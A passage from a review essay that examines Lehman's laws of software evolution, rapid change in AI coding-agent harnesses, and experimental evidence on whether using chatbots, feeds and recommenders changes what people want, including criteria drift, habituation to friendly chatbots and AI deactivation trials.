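Code size grew significantly in 23 of the 30 projects, which is informative because a project could have shrunk or stayed the same size. The result for change is much less informative. The researchers had chosen projects with at least five releases, and they pointed out that any project that keeps issuing releases satisfies the law on change. The running total of changes rose in every project, but a running total cannot fall. They therefore also measured the time between releases to see whether change was becoming more or less frequent.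 The gaps grew longer in seven projects and shorter in two, with no clear trend in the other 21.

The results did not settle whether Lehman's law of declining quality holds. Half of the 30 projects improved on an index of how easy code is to maintain, but 12 got worse on a measure of how much each part of a program depends on others. Neither measure covers user satisfaction, which was Lehman's own test of quality.

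The test of the feedback law used a formula that is stricter than the law itself. Lehman's collaborator Władysław Turski had proposed that if a program has size S and the team puts the same effort E into every release, the next release adds E/S². A program that gains 100 modules when it has 1,000 would gain only 25 when it has 2,000, because larger programs are harder to change. Growth departed significantly from this pattern in 19 of the 30 projects. This counts against Turski's formula, but users' requests could still feed back into development in some other way.

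A program can also stop growing while people continue to change it. *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013) covers the history of glibc, a library of basic functions that almost every Linux-based system relies on, from 1991 to 2011. The library grew by about 1,400 lines of code a month until 1994 and by about 7,500 a month from 1995 to 2005. Then growth stopped at just over a million lines, although developers kept fixing faults and adapting the library to new kinds of computer.

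The law of continuing growth implies that users should have become dissatisfied after 2005. But nearly all Linux-based systems still used glibc, even though alternatives were available. The library may not be a fair test, because its developers write it largely to satisfy published standards, which makes it closer to Lehman's P-type. The researchers treated it as E-type because those standards and the supported machines kept changing, and because Linux developers had been unhappy enough with it to maintain their own version for several years in the 1990s. If glibc is a borderline case, its history fits the idea that programs closer to human activities have more reason to grow, but one library cannot establish that.

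*Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (Torres, Baltes and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the five 1980 laws on 95 Java projects, leaving out conservation of familiarity. The study measured *entropy*, which is higher when a program's words and structures are more varied and harder to predict. The results agreed with continuing change and increasing complexity, and disagreed with self-regulation and organisational stability. Most earlier open-source studies had found no increase in complexity, but they usually relied on counts that measure something other than entropy, which may explain the difference. The agreement on continuing change was again almost guaranteed, because the study used actively maintained projects.

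### Rapid change in AI coding agents

AI coding agents are an extreme case of continuing change. An agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and selects what information to pass back to it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, while two established programming tools, VS Code and GitHub's command-line program, averaged fewer than one. Users filed thousands of reports and requests within months, faster than the developers could close them. About 30% of code changes were repairs.

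To find out what this activity achieved, the researchers ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on the same 50 programming tasks with the same language model. The share of tasks the agent solved did not improve significantly, but later releases processed nearly twice as much text and made nearly twice as many tool calls.

So a program can change and grow quickly without getting better at a central part of its job. The developers may still have been meeting other needs, since the test tasks were all bug fixes, and a release that adds security controls or connects to another product would not help with those. Later releases may also have suited newer models better than the one tested. The release history alone would look like a textbook case of Lehman's first law, but it would not show whether users were better served.

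### What counts of code leave out

Release histories record what developers did, and developers have many reasons to change a program besides users' needs. Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou suggest, without claiming hard evidence, that web applications keep growing because of competition. Lehman named "marketeers" alongside users as a source of growth. The boiler company's supplier might add a dictation feature because clerks need it, because a rival has it, or because dictation is in fashion, and the code would look the same in each case. Competition can also affect needs, since clerks who see a rival supplier's feature may realise they could use it.

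A system's growth also depends on how much labour goes into it. The growth of glibc sped up when it became standard in Linux-based systems, and Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues suggest that popularity brought in more effort. More developers can write more code even if users' needs are growing no faster than before. AI coding tools make growth an even weaker sign of need, because they reduce the effort it takes to write code.

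Size is a crude measure even of what a program can do. The number of files in glibc almost doubled around 1995 while the amount of working code grew slowly, because developers replaced old files with new ones that contained more comments.

A deeper problem is that the laws of continuing change and continuing growth are conditional. They state that users will become less satisfied unless developers adapt and extend the program. To test that, researchers would need to follow programs that people still use but developers no longer change, and ask users how satisfied they are. The studies of release histories didn't do this. They mostly followed programs that developers were still changing, so they show that developers thought the changes worthwhile, but not what would have happened without them.

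The laws are also easy to protect from contrary evidence. Herraiz and colleagues set aside the abandoned projects in Koch's sample partly because, they argued, a program that doesn't evolve cannot be E-type. That may be reasonable for an abandoned hobby project. But if researchers say that any program that stops changing isn't E-type, no program can break the law of continuing change. To test the law, they would have to decide which programs are E-type before looking at their histories.

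The evidence shows that programs people keep using and maintaining rarely stay the same, and that most grow for years, so an organisation should not expect its requirements to be final when a system is delivered. How much of the change comes from the programs' own effects is unknown. Case studies such as Orlikowski's, where a shared database created a need to control who could read it, are still the best evidence that any of it does. Lehman's uncertainty principle also stands, because it doesn't depend on growth rates. A single case in which use makes an assumption false is enough to show that a program can go wrong with no change to its code.

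Researchers could estimate the share of co-evolution from users' requests instead of code, by counting the consequential requirements, which nobody would have had without the program, in a random sample of requests. Lehman's claim about rising standards needs a different test, since users can think less of a program without requesting anything. Researchers could ask the same people to rate the same outputs every few months. If the ratings fell, the change would be in the people, who might have raised their standards or started to notice faults that were there from the beginning.

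## Finding out what one wants by using a system

After using a program for a year, people can ask more of it without wanting anything new. They may have wanted the same things all along without noticing, or a vague want may have become definite once they had something to react to. If so, a supplier that retrains its system on users' latest choices is only catching up with what they already wanted.

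It is hard to tell from a record of someone's choices whether she found out what she wanted by using the system. Suppose a clerk at a boiler company starts rejecting an AI assistant's drafts in March that she would have sent to customers in January. She may have learned that the assistant can attach a diagram of the boiler's controls, which she would have liked in January had she known it was possible. Or she may have formed a new standard. After reading two hundred apologies for missed appointments, she may have decided that a good apology gives the reason, something she had never thought about before. Or she may have become more skilled with the tool. She now types "shut-off steps first, then two short sentences", gets what she always wanted, and no longer accepts the drafts that vaguer instructions produce.

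The supplier's record contains a rejected draft in each case, but the right response differs. The supplier could have told her about diagrams in January, but asking for her view on apologies then would not have helped, because she didn't have one. If her skill has improved but her wants have not changed, retraining the assistant on her rejections would adjust it to a change that never happened.

### Learning more about an answer after acting on it

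People usually rate a chatbot's answer before they try to use it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks for a rating right after a conversation and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating 40 times and lowered it in 32 of those cases.

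One participant, an estate agent, had told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence because ChatGPT had described it to her. She revised her rating after a colleague told her that the policy had been repealed. She had wanted a correct answer all along, but only then learned that she didn't have one. Another participant came closer to forming a standard. The study's repeated questions made her notice how often chatbots agreed with her, so she lost some confidence in them.

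The study is too small to show how common either change is. Trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant shift. It passed the threshold only narrowly (p = 0.045), and that is weak evidence when researchers test five qualities.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether predicting users' reactions could replace a trial with real users, using a tool that writes personalised research reports. Real users raised wants that the developers' earlier evaluation had missed. The researchers then gave four language models the same material the users had seen and asked them to predict which outputs each user would like. The models did no better than a rule that always guesses the more common answer. These results support the idea that some wants become apparent only through use, but they don't show whether the users already had those wants.

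### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *criteria drift* for a change in a person's standards for judging outputs that comes from judging them. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's answers. EvalGen suggests criteria, the developer edits them and marks a sample of answers good or bad, and the tool picks the checks that best agree with those marks.

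Nine developers who build products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. A model had to extract up to three well-known names, excluding hashtags, from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence. The developers needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out those criteria by grading. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted one they already had.

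Two of the examples suggest different things about what the developers learned. In one, the model sometimes dropped the symbol from a hashtag such as #Nike and listed Nike as a name. The rule against hashtags didn't cover this, so one developer had to ask whether it was acceptable. That developer seems to have been filling a gap in the standard. In the other example, two developers at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to pass answers in which most items were proper nouns. They may have realised that their rule was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage, and their grades would be the same in either case.

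Shankar and colleagues doubted that the criteria would have settled if the developers had graded for another hour or two, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. The study did not run long enough to check. It also had no second group grading a different model's outputs, so it can't show how far the final criteria depended on which outputs the developers saw.

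Grading answers does not always improve the grader's standard. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged a language model's answers over three rounds. They tended to merge separate criteria into a few overall impressions, and to reward dense answers with many references whether or not the references were credible. An evaluator who comes to expect ten references after judging such answers may have a standard that serves her worse than the one she started with.

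### Whether the same people become harder to please

The nine developers graded different answers in a single session. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 scientists at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system and a seventh was written by people. The scientists did not know that the seventh idea was the same both times.

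Scores for the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. A single scientist's score would have had to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than ordinary inconsistency. The scientists did not detectably change how much weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

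Between rounds, the researchers tuned the AI system's selection of ideas to the first set of ratings. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but after they subtracted the change in each scientist's rating of the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They concluded that the improvement was transient. But the interval is also compatible with a real gain of 0.29, so it is safer to conclude that the study does not show whether tuning helped. The study is better evidence that people's ratings are noisy than that their standards drift.

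A far larger study did find a steady change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end as at the start.

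The rise was about the same when the researchers compared each voter with their own earlier votes, so a change in who was voting can't explain it. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had picked up their standards elsewhere, perhaps from better models. This is good evidence for one part of Lehman's law of declining quality, that users become harder to please. However, the requests were new each time, and the data did not include their text. The rise was smaller but still clear for easy requests in English, at 1.30 points a month.

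Chen and colleagues could not tell whether voters had come to expect more from answers or had become better at noticing flaws. In their model, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below her threshold. Suppose she scores two answers 6 and 5 out of 10, and her threshold is 5. She votes for the first. If her threshold rises to 7, she rejects both. She also rejects both if her threshold stays at 5 but she now spots an invented fact in each answer and scores them 4 and 3. She ranks the two answers the same way in all three cases. Chen and colleagues suggest showing people answers with known flaws to test whether they catch more than before. That would work for invented facts, but probably not for warmth or bluntness, since people don't agree on which of these is a flaw.

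### Prompt adaptation

Changes in skill are easier to isolate because an experimenter can assign the goal. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave each participant a picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts for an image generator. They randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another model, GPT-4, rewrote each prompt without the user's knowledge. The April 2025 version of the paper reports results for 1,893 participants.

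People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target picture than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24% longer. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, the average similarity to the target rose by 0.0084. The prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079. So about half of the gain came from the better model and the other half from *prompt adaptation*. This is the term for the changes people make to their prompts in response to what a model can do. The longer prompts did not detectably improve results on DALL-E 2, which could not use the extra detail. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, partly because GPT-4 added details that the user had not asked for.

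Everyone was trying to copy the picture, so the longer prompts can't reflect a change in what people wanted. But a supplier who saw only the prompts might conclude that users of the new model had come to want detailed pictures. The total gain was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the study compared different people rather than the same people before and after an upgrade. In the journal version, published in 2026, Jahani and colleagues conclude that how much adaptation matters depends on the task and the system's design.

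Skill and wants are harder to separate outside an experiment. A clerk who learns to ask for diagrams also learns what diagrams are good for, and may start to want them in emails where she would once have thought them unnecessary.

### Whether there was an earlier preference to discover

The question of whether a want existed before someone used a system may not always have an answer. In a well-known type of experiment on decision-making, people consider two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the bet they are more likely to win but put a higher price on the other. Choosing and pricing should rank the bets the same way, but for these people they give opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, take such reversals as evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. Simon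 (2008) cites others who have called preferences "invented rather than found".

If the boiler company's manager constructed her preference for warm emails while comparing drafts, she had no earlier preference to discover or for the assistant to change. Someone who says that she discovered her taste, or that the assistant changed it, assumes that she already had a definite taste in January.

One solution is to ask what she would have preferred in January if someone had shown her both kinds of email. That question can have an answer even if she had never considered it, just as there is a fact about whether a person would enjoy a fruit they have never tasted. This works if she would have preferred the warm email no matter how she was asked. But if she would have picked whichever email she saw first, the facts in January don't determine which she preferred. In that case, using the system gave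 her a definite preference, and using it differently could have given her the opposite one.

Some of the judgements that developers use for training may express preferences formed on the spot, or no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In one dataset, a participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. It is unlikely that the participant's preferences changed between these ratings. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which impression came to mind.

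In that dataset, about 20% of the near-identical pairs received ratings that differed by 15 points or more. The researchers examined 44 such pairs in which the text was identical. They judged that 25 came from people with no real preference and 14 from people who had constructed one on the spot. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings and depend on how the researchers read each case. But they show that two different ratings are not enough to establish that a person discovered a preference or changed one.

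The extent to which people construct their preferences as they choose also varies. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, tried to limit the influence of context by showing people the range of each feature before asking them to choose. Someone who knows the range has less reason to take cues from the particular options in front of her.

### Tests for telling discovery from change

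Asking the manager whether she would have agreed in January if someone had shown her the same warm email can't reliably show whether she has discovered an old preference, because people remember their earlier views poorly. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) reports an experiment in which people read a text that supported or opposed what they believed and then tried to recall their original belief. Their recollections leaned towards their current belief. A manager whose taste had changed would therefore tend to remember that she had always liked warm emails.

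People can also defend choices they never made. In studies of *choice blindness*, researchers secretly swap a person's answer for a different one and ask the person to explain it. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) did this with a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the altered replies. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did the same with 50 people who were comparing AI-written answers, as annotators do to produce training data. Thirty-nine of them missed all four swaps, and the reasons they gave were as long as those for their real choices. The false answer can also replace the real one in memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had missed a swap later misremembered their answer in the direction of the swap 68% of the time, while they changed 19% of their unaltered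 answers.

To avoid relying on memory, the company could show the manager pairs of sample emails in January and record her choices. If she picks the warm ones before the assistant arrives, the assistant did not give her that taste. But someone has to choose the samples before knowing which differences will matter, and nobody in January was thinking about warmth. And if she picked the blunt ones, that wouldn't prove that her wants later changed. She may have thought that customers preferred short emails, and learned otherwise from their replies.

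Asking the manager once is also risky if she is making up her mind as she answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the same question at different times, in different words and with the options in a different order. A person with no real preference will tend to give inconsistent answers. Repeated questions can show that the manager's taste in December is stable, but not whether she acquired it recently. They also don't reveal when someone consistently misreads the question, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

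Another test is to take the assistant away for a month and see whether the manager still finds the old emails rude. Even if she does, she may not have learned something about herself, because acquired preferences can also persist. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people came to prefer faces they believed they had chosen, and still preferred them after learning that the choices had been random. It is unclear how long such effects last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found no difference in ratings after two weeks, but cites another study in which preferences created by choosing lasted more than two years.

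A standard can also fade even if it was genuine. If the clerks go back to looking up facts themselves, they will stop asking for drafts that mark which facts come from the customer's file. But they needed those marks while they were checking drafts, and they will need them again when the assistant returns.

A better test would give different people different experiences. The boiler company could randomly assign each office an assistant that writes either warm or blunt drafts. If managers in both groups came to prefer warm emails, the drafts probably didn't cause the change. Something outside the offices might have, such as warm emails from the managers' banks, just as the newcomers to Chatbot Arena brought higher standards with them.

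If each group came to prefer its own style, the drafts probably influenced the managers, but they might have done so by giving them new information. Managers with warm drafts would have seen how customers respond to warmth, while the others would not. The company could give both groups the same information by showing them the same emails and customer replies before asking them to choose. If the groups still disagreed, the cause would be less likely to be a difference in knowledge and more likely to be habituation or attachment to the assistant.

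## Experiments on whether AI use changes what people want

Researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, video recommendations and social media feeds, much as the boiler company could assign warm and blunt assistants to its offices. People changed in some way in most of these experiments, but they can change what they do or say without changing what they want.

*Preference change* is a change in what a person wants, not in what she knows about her options or herself. If the manager's preferences have changed, she would choose a different email in December than in January, given the same facts. Several other changes can look the same to an observer.

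A clerk who uses an AI assistant may only have changed her beliefs, for instance about which emails customers like. If she opens the assistant every morning without thinking, she has a *habit*, and might be just as happy to type if the assistant disappeared. *Habituation* is a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly, so a friendly remark from the assistant that pleased her in January goes unnoticed by June. It differs from criteria drift because her standard for a good remark can stay the same while her pleasure fades. *Dependence* means she finds it hard to work without the assistant, perhaps because she has forgotten how to look up part numbers, and she may wish she didn't need it.

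One of these changes can lead to another, as when people come to like something they do out of habit. Click counts can't distinguish between the changes, so an experiment is more informative if it measures people's pleasure, use of the system and intentions separately.

### A month with a friendly or reserved chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of whether AI use changes what people want, with 3,534 UK adults in total. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the smaller trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

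The chatbots differed in how much *relationship-seeking* behaviour they showed, which included jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience, and signs of interest in the user's life. Each participant got one of five levels, from very reserved to very friendly, with the model's normal manner in the middle. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own emotional lives or British policy, and gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

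Developers usually make a chatbot friendlier by adding an instruction, but a user can then ask it to be less friendly. Kirk and colleagues instead used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to those a language model computes partway through processing text. They derived the vector from thousands of pairs of friendly and reserved replies. Adding it made the model's replies friendlier, adding half of it had a milder effect, and subtracting it made the replies more reserved. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model barely changed, while models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

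After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than reserved ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of friendly chatbots had fallen by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points in total, and ratings of reserved chatbots had risen by 0.19 per session, or about 3.6 in total. So habituation to friendliness explains slightly less than half of the narrowing, and the rest came from people warming to the reserved chatbots.

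People found the friendly and reserved versions equally helpful throughout the month. The moderately friendly version was the most appealing, and the friendliest one put some people off.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone may pick up her phone more often each month while enjoying it less. In severe cases, such as some drug addictions, people keep wanting something that gives them little pleasure and does them harm.

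Kirk and colleagues' main measure of wanting was *separation distress*. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Agreement was about 6 points higher among people with friendly chatbots. It also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with friendlier versions. Over the same weeks, participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

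The rise is hard to interpret because it came mainly from the final week. On earlier Fridays, participants knew the conversations would resume on Monday, but on the last Friday the conversations were ending for good. The same question now concerned a larger loss, so the answers may reflect a reaction to the ending rather than an attachment that grew week by week. The faster rise with friendlier versions was also barely significant (p = 0.045). The 6-point difference between the groups is more reliable because everyone faced the same ending.

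To check these answers against behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high in the month-long trial as in the single-session trial, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two. Within the month-long trial, people were about as likely to say goodbye to a reserved chatbot as to a friendly one.

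Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. They found that 23.0% wanted the AI more while liking it less, and called this a sign of dependency forming. That label is too strong, because chance alone could produce a larger share. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a friendly chatbot instead of a reserved one, about one more person wanted the AI more while liking it less.

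At the start and end of the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in the future, which was the measure closest to preference change. After adjusting for their first ratings, people with friendly chatbots finished 5.8 points higher than people with reserved ones (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Among people who had only one session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

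Because the comparison was randomised, the chatbot's friendliness caused the difference. But part of the difference may come from reserved chatbots putting people off, and people can state an intention without acting on it. The participants' beliefs may also have changed. Those with friendly chatbots saw the AI as more like a friend than a tool, by 14 points, and were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious. Someone who comes to think that a chatbot has feelings has a new reason to keep it company, even if what she wants has not changed.

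Participants are less likely to have learned that AI companionship was good for them. Friendly chatbots lifted people's mood slightly during conversations, but after a month they had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

The trials have other limits. People normally choose their chatbot and talk to it when they like, whereas these participants were assigned one and paid for every session. The model was Llama 3.1, which was much smaller than the best models even then. But its moderately friendly version was fairly realistic. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, the typical 2025 model fell between that version and the neutral one.

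### Why first impressions overstate later approval

Developers mostly collect approval feedback on single replies or short conversations, when friendliness appeals most. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendly chatbots had almost three times as large an advantage in the first session as they did after a month. A preference model trained on first-session ratings would therefore score friendliness higher than regular users would, and an assistant trained on those scores would be friendlier than those users would like.

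Friendly chatbots were still ahead at the twentieth session, so later ratings would also have favoured them, and the mistake would only be about how strongly people preferred them. The size of the error may also differ in real training, because developers often ask people to compare two replies side by side, while these participants rated one chatbot at a time.

Topic had a similar effect. In the first session, people who discussed their emotional lives rated the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy did. Averaged over the whole month, their ratings were not detectably higher. Yet they came to rely on it more. By the fourth week, they scored about 10 points higher on a measure that combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it told them.

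A developer could reduce the error by asking regular users for ratings after several weeks, or by giving more weight to helpfulness, since neither friendly nor reserved chatbots gained an advantage on it. The drawback of late ratings is that, although people know a chatbot better after a month of use, it may also have influenced them by then.

### Two weeks without AI

Another approach is to take AI away from people who already use it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of common assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected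 were about relationships or personal reflection.

The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the fourteen-day group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The fourteen-day group also reported seeing more people in person. The study found no significant effect on mood, general wellbeing or hours worked.

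Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. About 8% of the fourteen-day group's written answers mentioned turning to other people in this way, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

All of this could happen without any change in what people want. A person who wants a recipe and can't ask ChatGPT may ask her mother, then go back to ChatGPT as soon as the block ends. If two weeks without AI had changed what she wanted, she would probably use it less once she was free to choose. In a survey two weeks later, people from the fourteen-day group reported using AI less than the others, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. People in the fourteen-day group may only have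 come to think of themselves as lighter users, or the records may have come from too few people and varied too much to show a real reduction.

Loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower at that point. The follow-up did not repeat the questions about time spent with others, so it is unclear whether people had kept up their new contacts.

The sample also limits the result. METR's developers had refused to work without AI. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give it up for $40 a week, which leaves out those who would miss it most. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the end of the main study, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. About a fifth of the fourteen-day participants who finished had used AI when they weren't supposed to. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to two weeks without AI may expect to become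 more sociable and answer accordingly.

### Words people pick up from chatbots

People can adopt something from a chatbot without deciding to. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, substantially enlarged in July 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched unscripted speech for words characteristic of ChatGPT. They chose speech because writers can paste in a chatbot's text, while podcast speakers have to produce the words themselves.

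To find the words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models edit texts that people had written, and counted which words became more common. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They then searched 824,634 podcast episodes for these words and compared each one with a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They weighted each mixture to match the word's trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

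Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts about 44% more often than the comparison predicted. The increase was smaller in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common. The researchers found no similar rise when they tested earlier dates, so the words were probably not already becoming more common.

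An experiment with 496 people showed that a conversation with a chatbot can by itself change which words people use afterward. Participants played a game in which they identified pictures from a chatbot's descriptions. Where two words fit the same thing, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose one for the chatbot to use consistently. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

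In the final task, participants chose directly between the two words and picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Yakura and colleagues treat this as a shift in preference. It may be one, but a word heard minutes earlier also comes to mind more easily, and most people have no reason to care whether they say "mug" or "cup". To show that participants had come to prefer the word, the researchers would need to find that they still chose it weeks later, or when the other word was just as fresh in their minds.

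The later history of "delve" also suggests that a habit of speech can be shallow. The word became less common from mid-2024, when people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. Speakers may have dropped it because they did not want to sound like a chatbot. If so, picking up ChatGPT's vocabulary had not changed that wish. But OpenAI's newer models also used "delve" less than people do, so speakers may have been copying them. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

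### Recommendations on YouTube and X

Recommendation systems choose what to show people partly from their past behaviour, and many critics have accused them of making users' politics more extreme. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a website that imitated YouTube. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of them, participants chose what to watch next from four recommendations. One version of the system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while the other offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that didn't.

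The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered it among those conservatives chose by 12. But choosing at random from the slanted lists would have moved these shares by about 12 points, so people could have changed what they watched without developing a new taste for partisan videos.

People's views of the policies barely changed. The researchers found only two significant effects, both in the same experiment, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, they chose the videos for people and made some sequences steadily more extreme, again with little effect. The questions could detect some persuasion, because moderates' views did depend on whether the opening video was liberal or conservative.

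An average session lasted 23 minutes, so these results don't rule out an effect from months of viewing. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment on X (formerly Twitter), reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts users followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed selected and reordered posts and added some from accounts users did not follow. The main results cover 4,965 people.

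Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative opinions on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They also gave higher priority to issues such as crime, immigration and inflation. But they were no more likely to identify with the Republican party, and their feelings towards the two parties did not become more polarised.

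Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the opinions of people already using it. Gauthier and colleagues traced part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users who had just switched to it began to follow such accounts, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feed as well. The share of that feed taken up by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched.

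The algorithm may therefore keep influencing people after they stop using it, but this doesn't necessarily mean their wants have changed for good. Users who still follow an activist keep reading the same arguments every day, and their opinions might drift back if they unfollowed the account. The asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed, as only 24% of participants had before the study, respond differently to an algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other known traits, but could not adjust for others, such as a desire for control.

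The X result makes it harder to interpret experiments that take a system away. Researchers who ran only the half of the study that switched the algorithm off might have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect. Zhao and colleagues' study has the same weakness, because its participants had already been using ChatGPT for at least a month. If AI had changed what they wanted in a lasting way, two weeks without it might not reveal the change.

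It is also unclear how much of the shift on X reflects a change in what people want. Opinions about the investigations depend on both what people believe happened and what they value. Policy priorities are closer to wants, but a person who reads more posts about crime may rank crime higher because she now believes it is more common.

### The demand for GPT-4o's return

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users demanded it back. According to a timeline kept by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 8 August to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the Plus plan, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman said that people's attachment to particular models seemed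 stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies, and he called the sudden removal a mistake.

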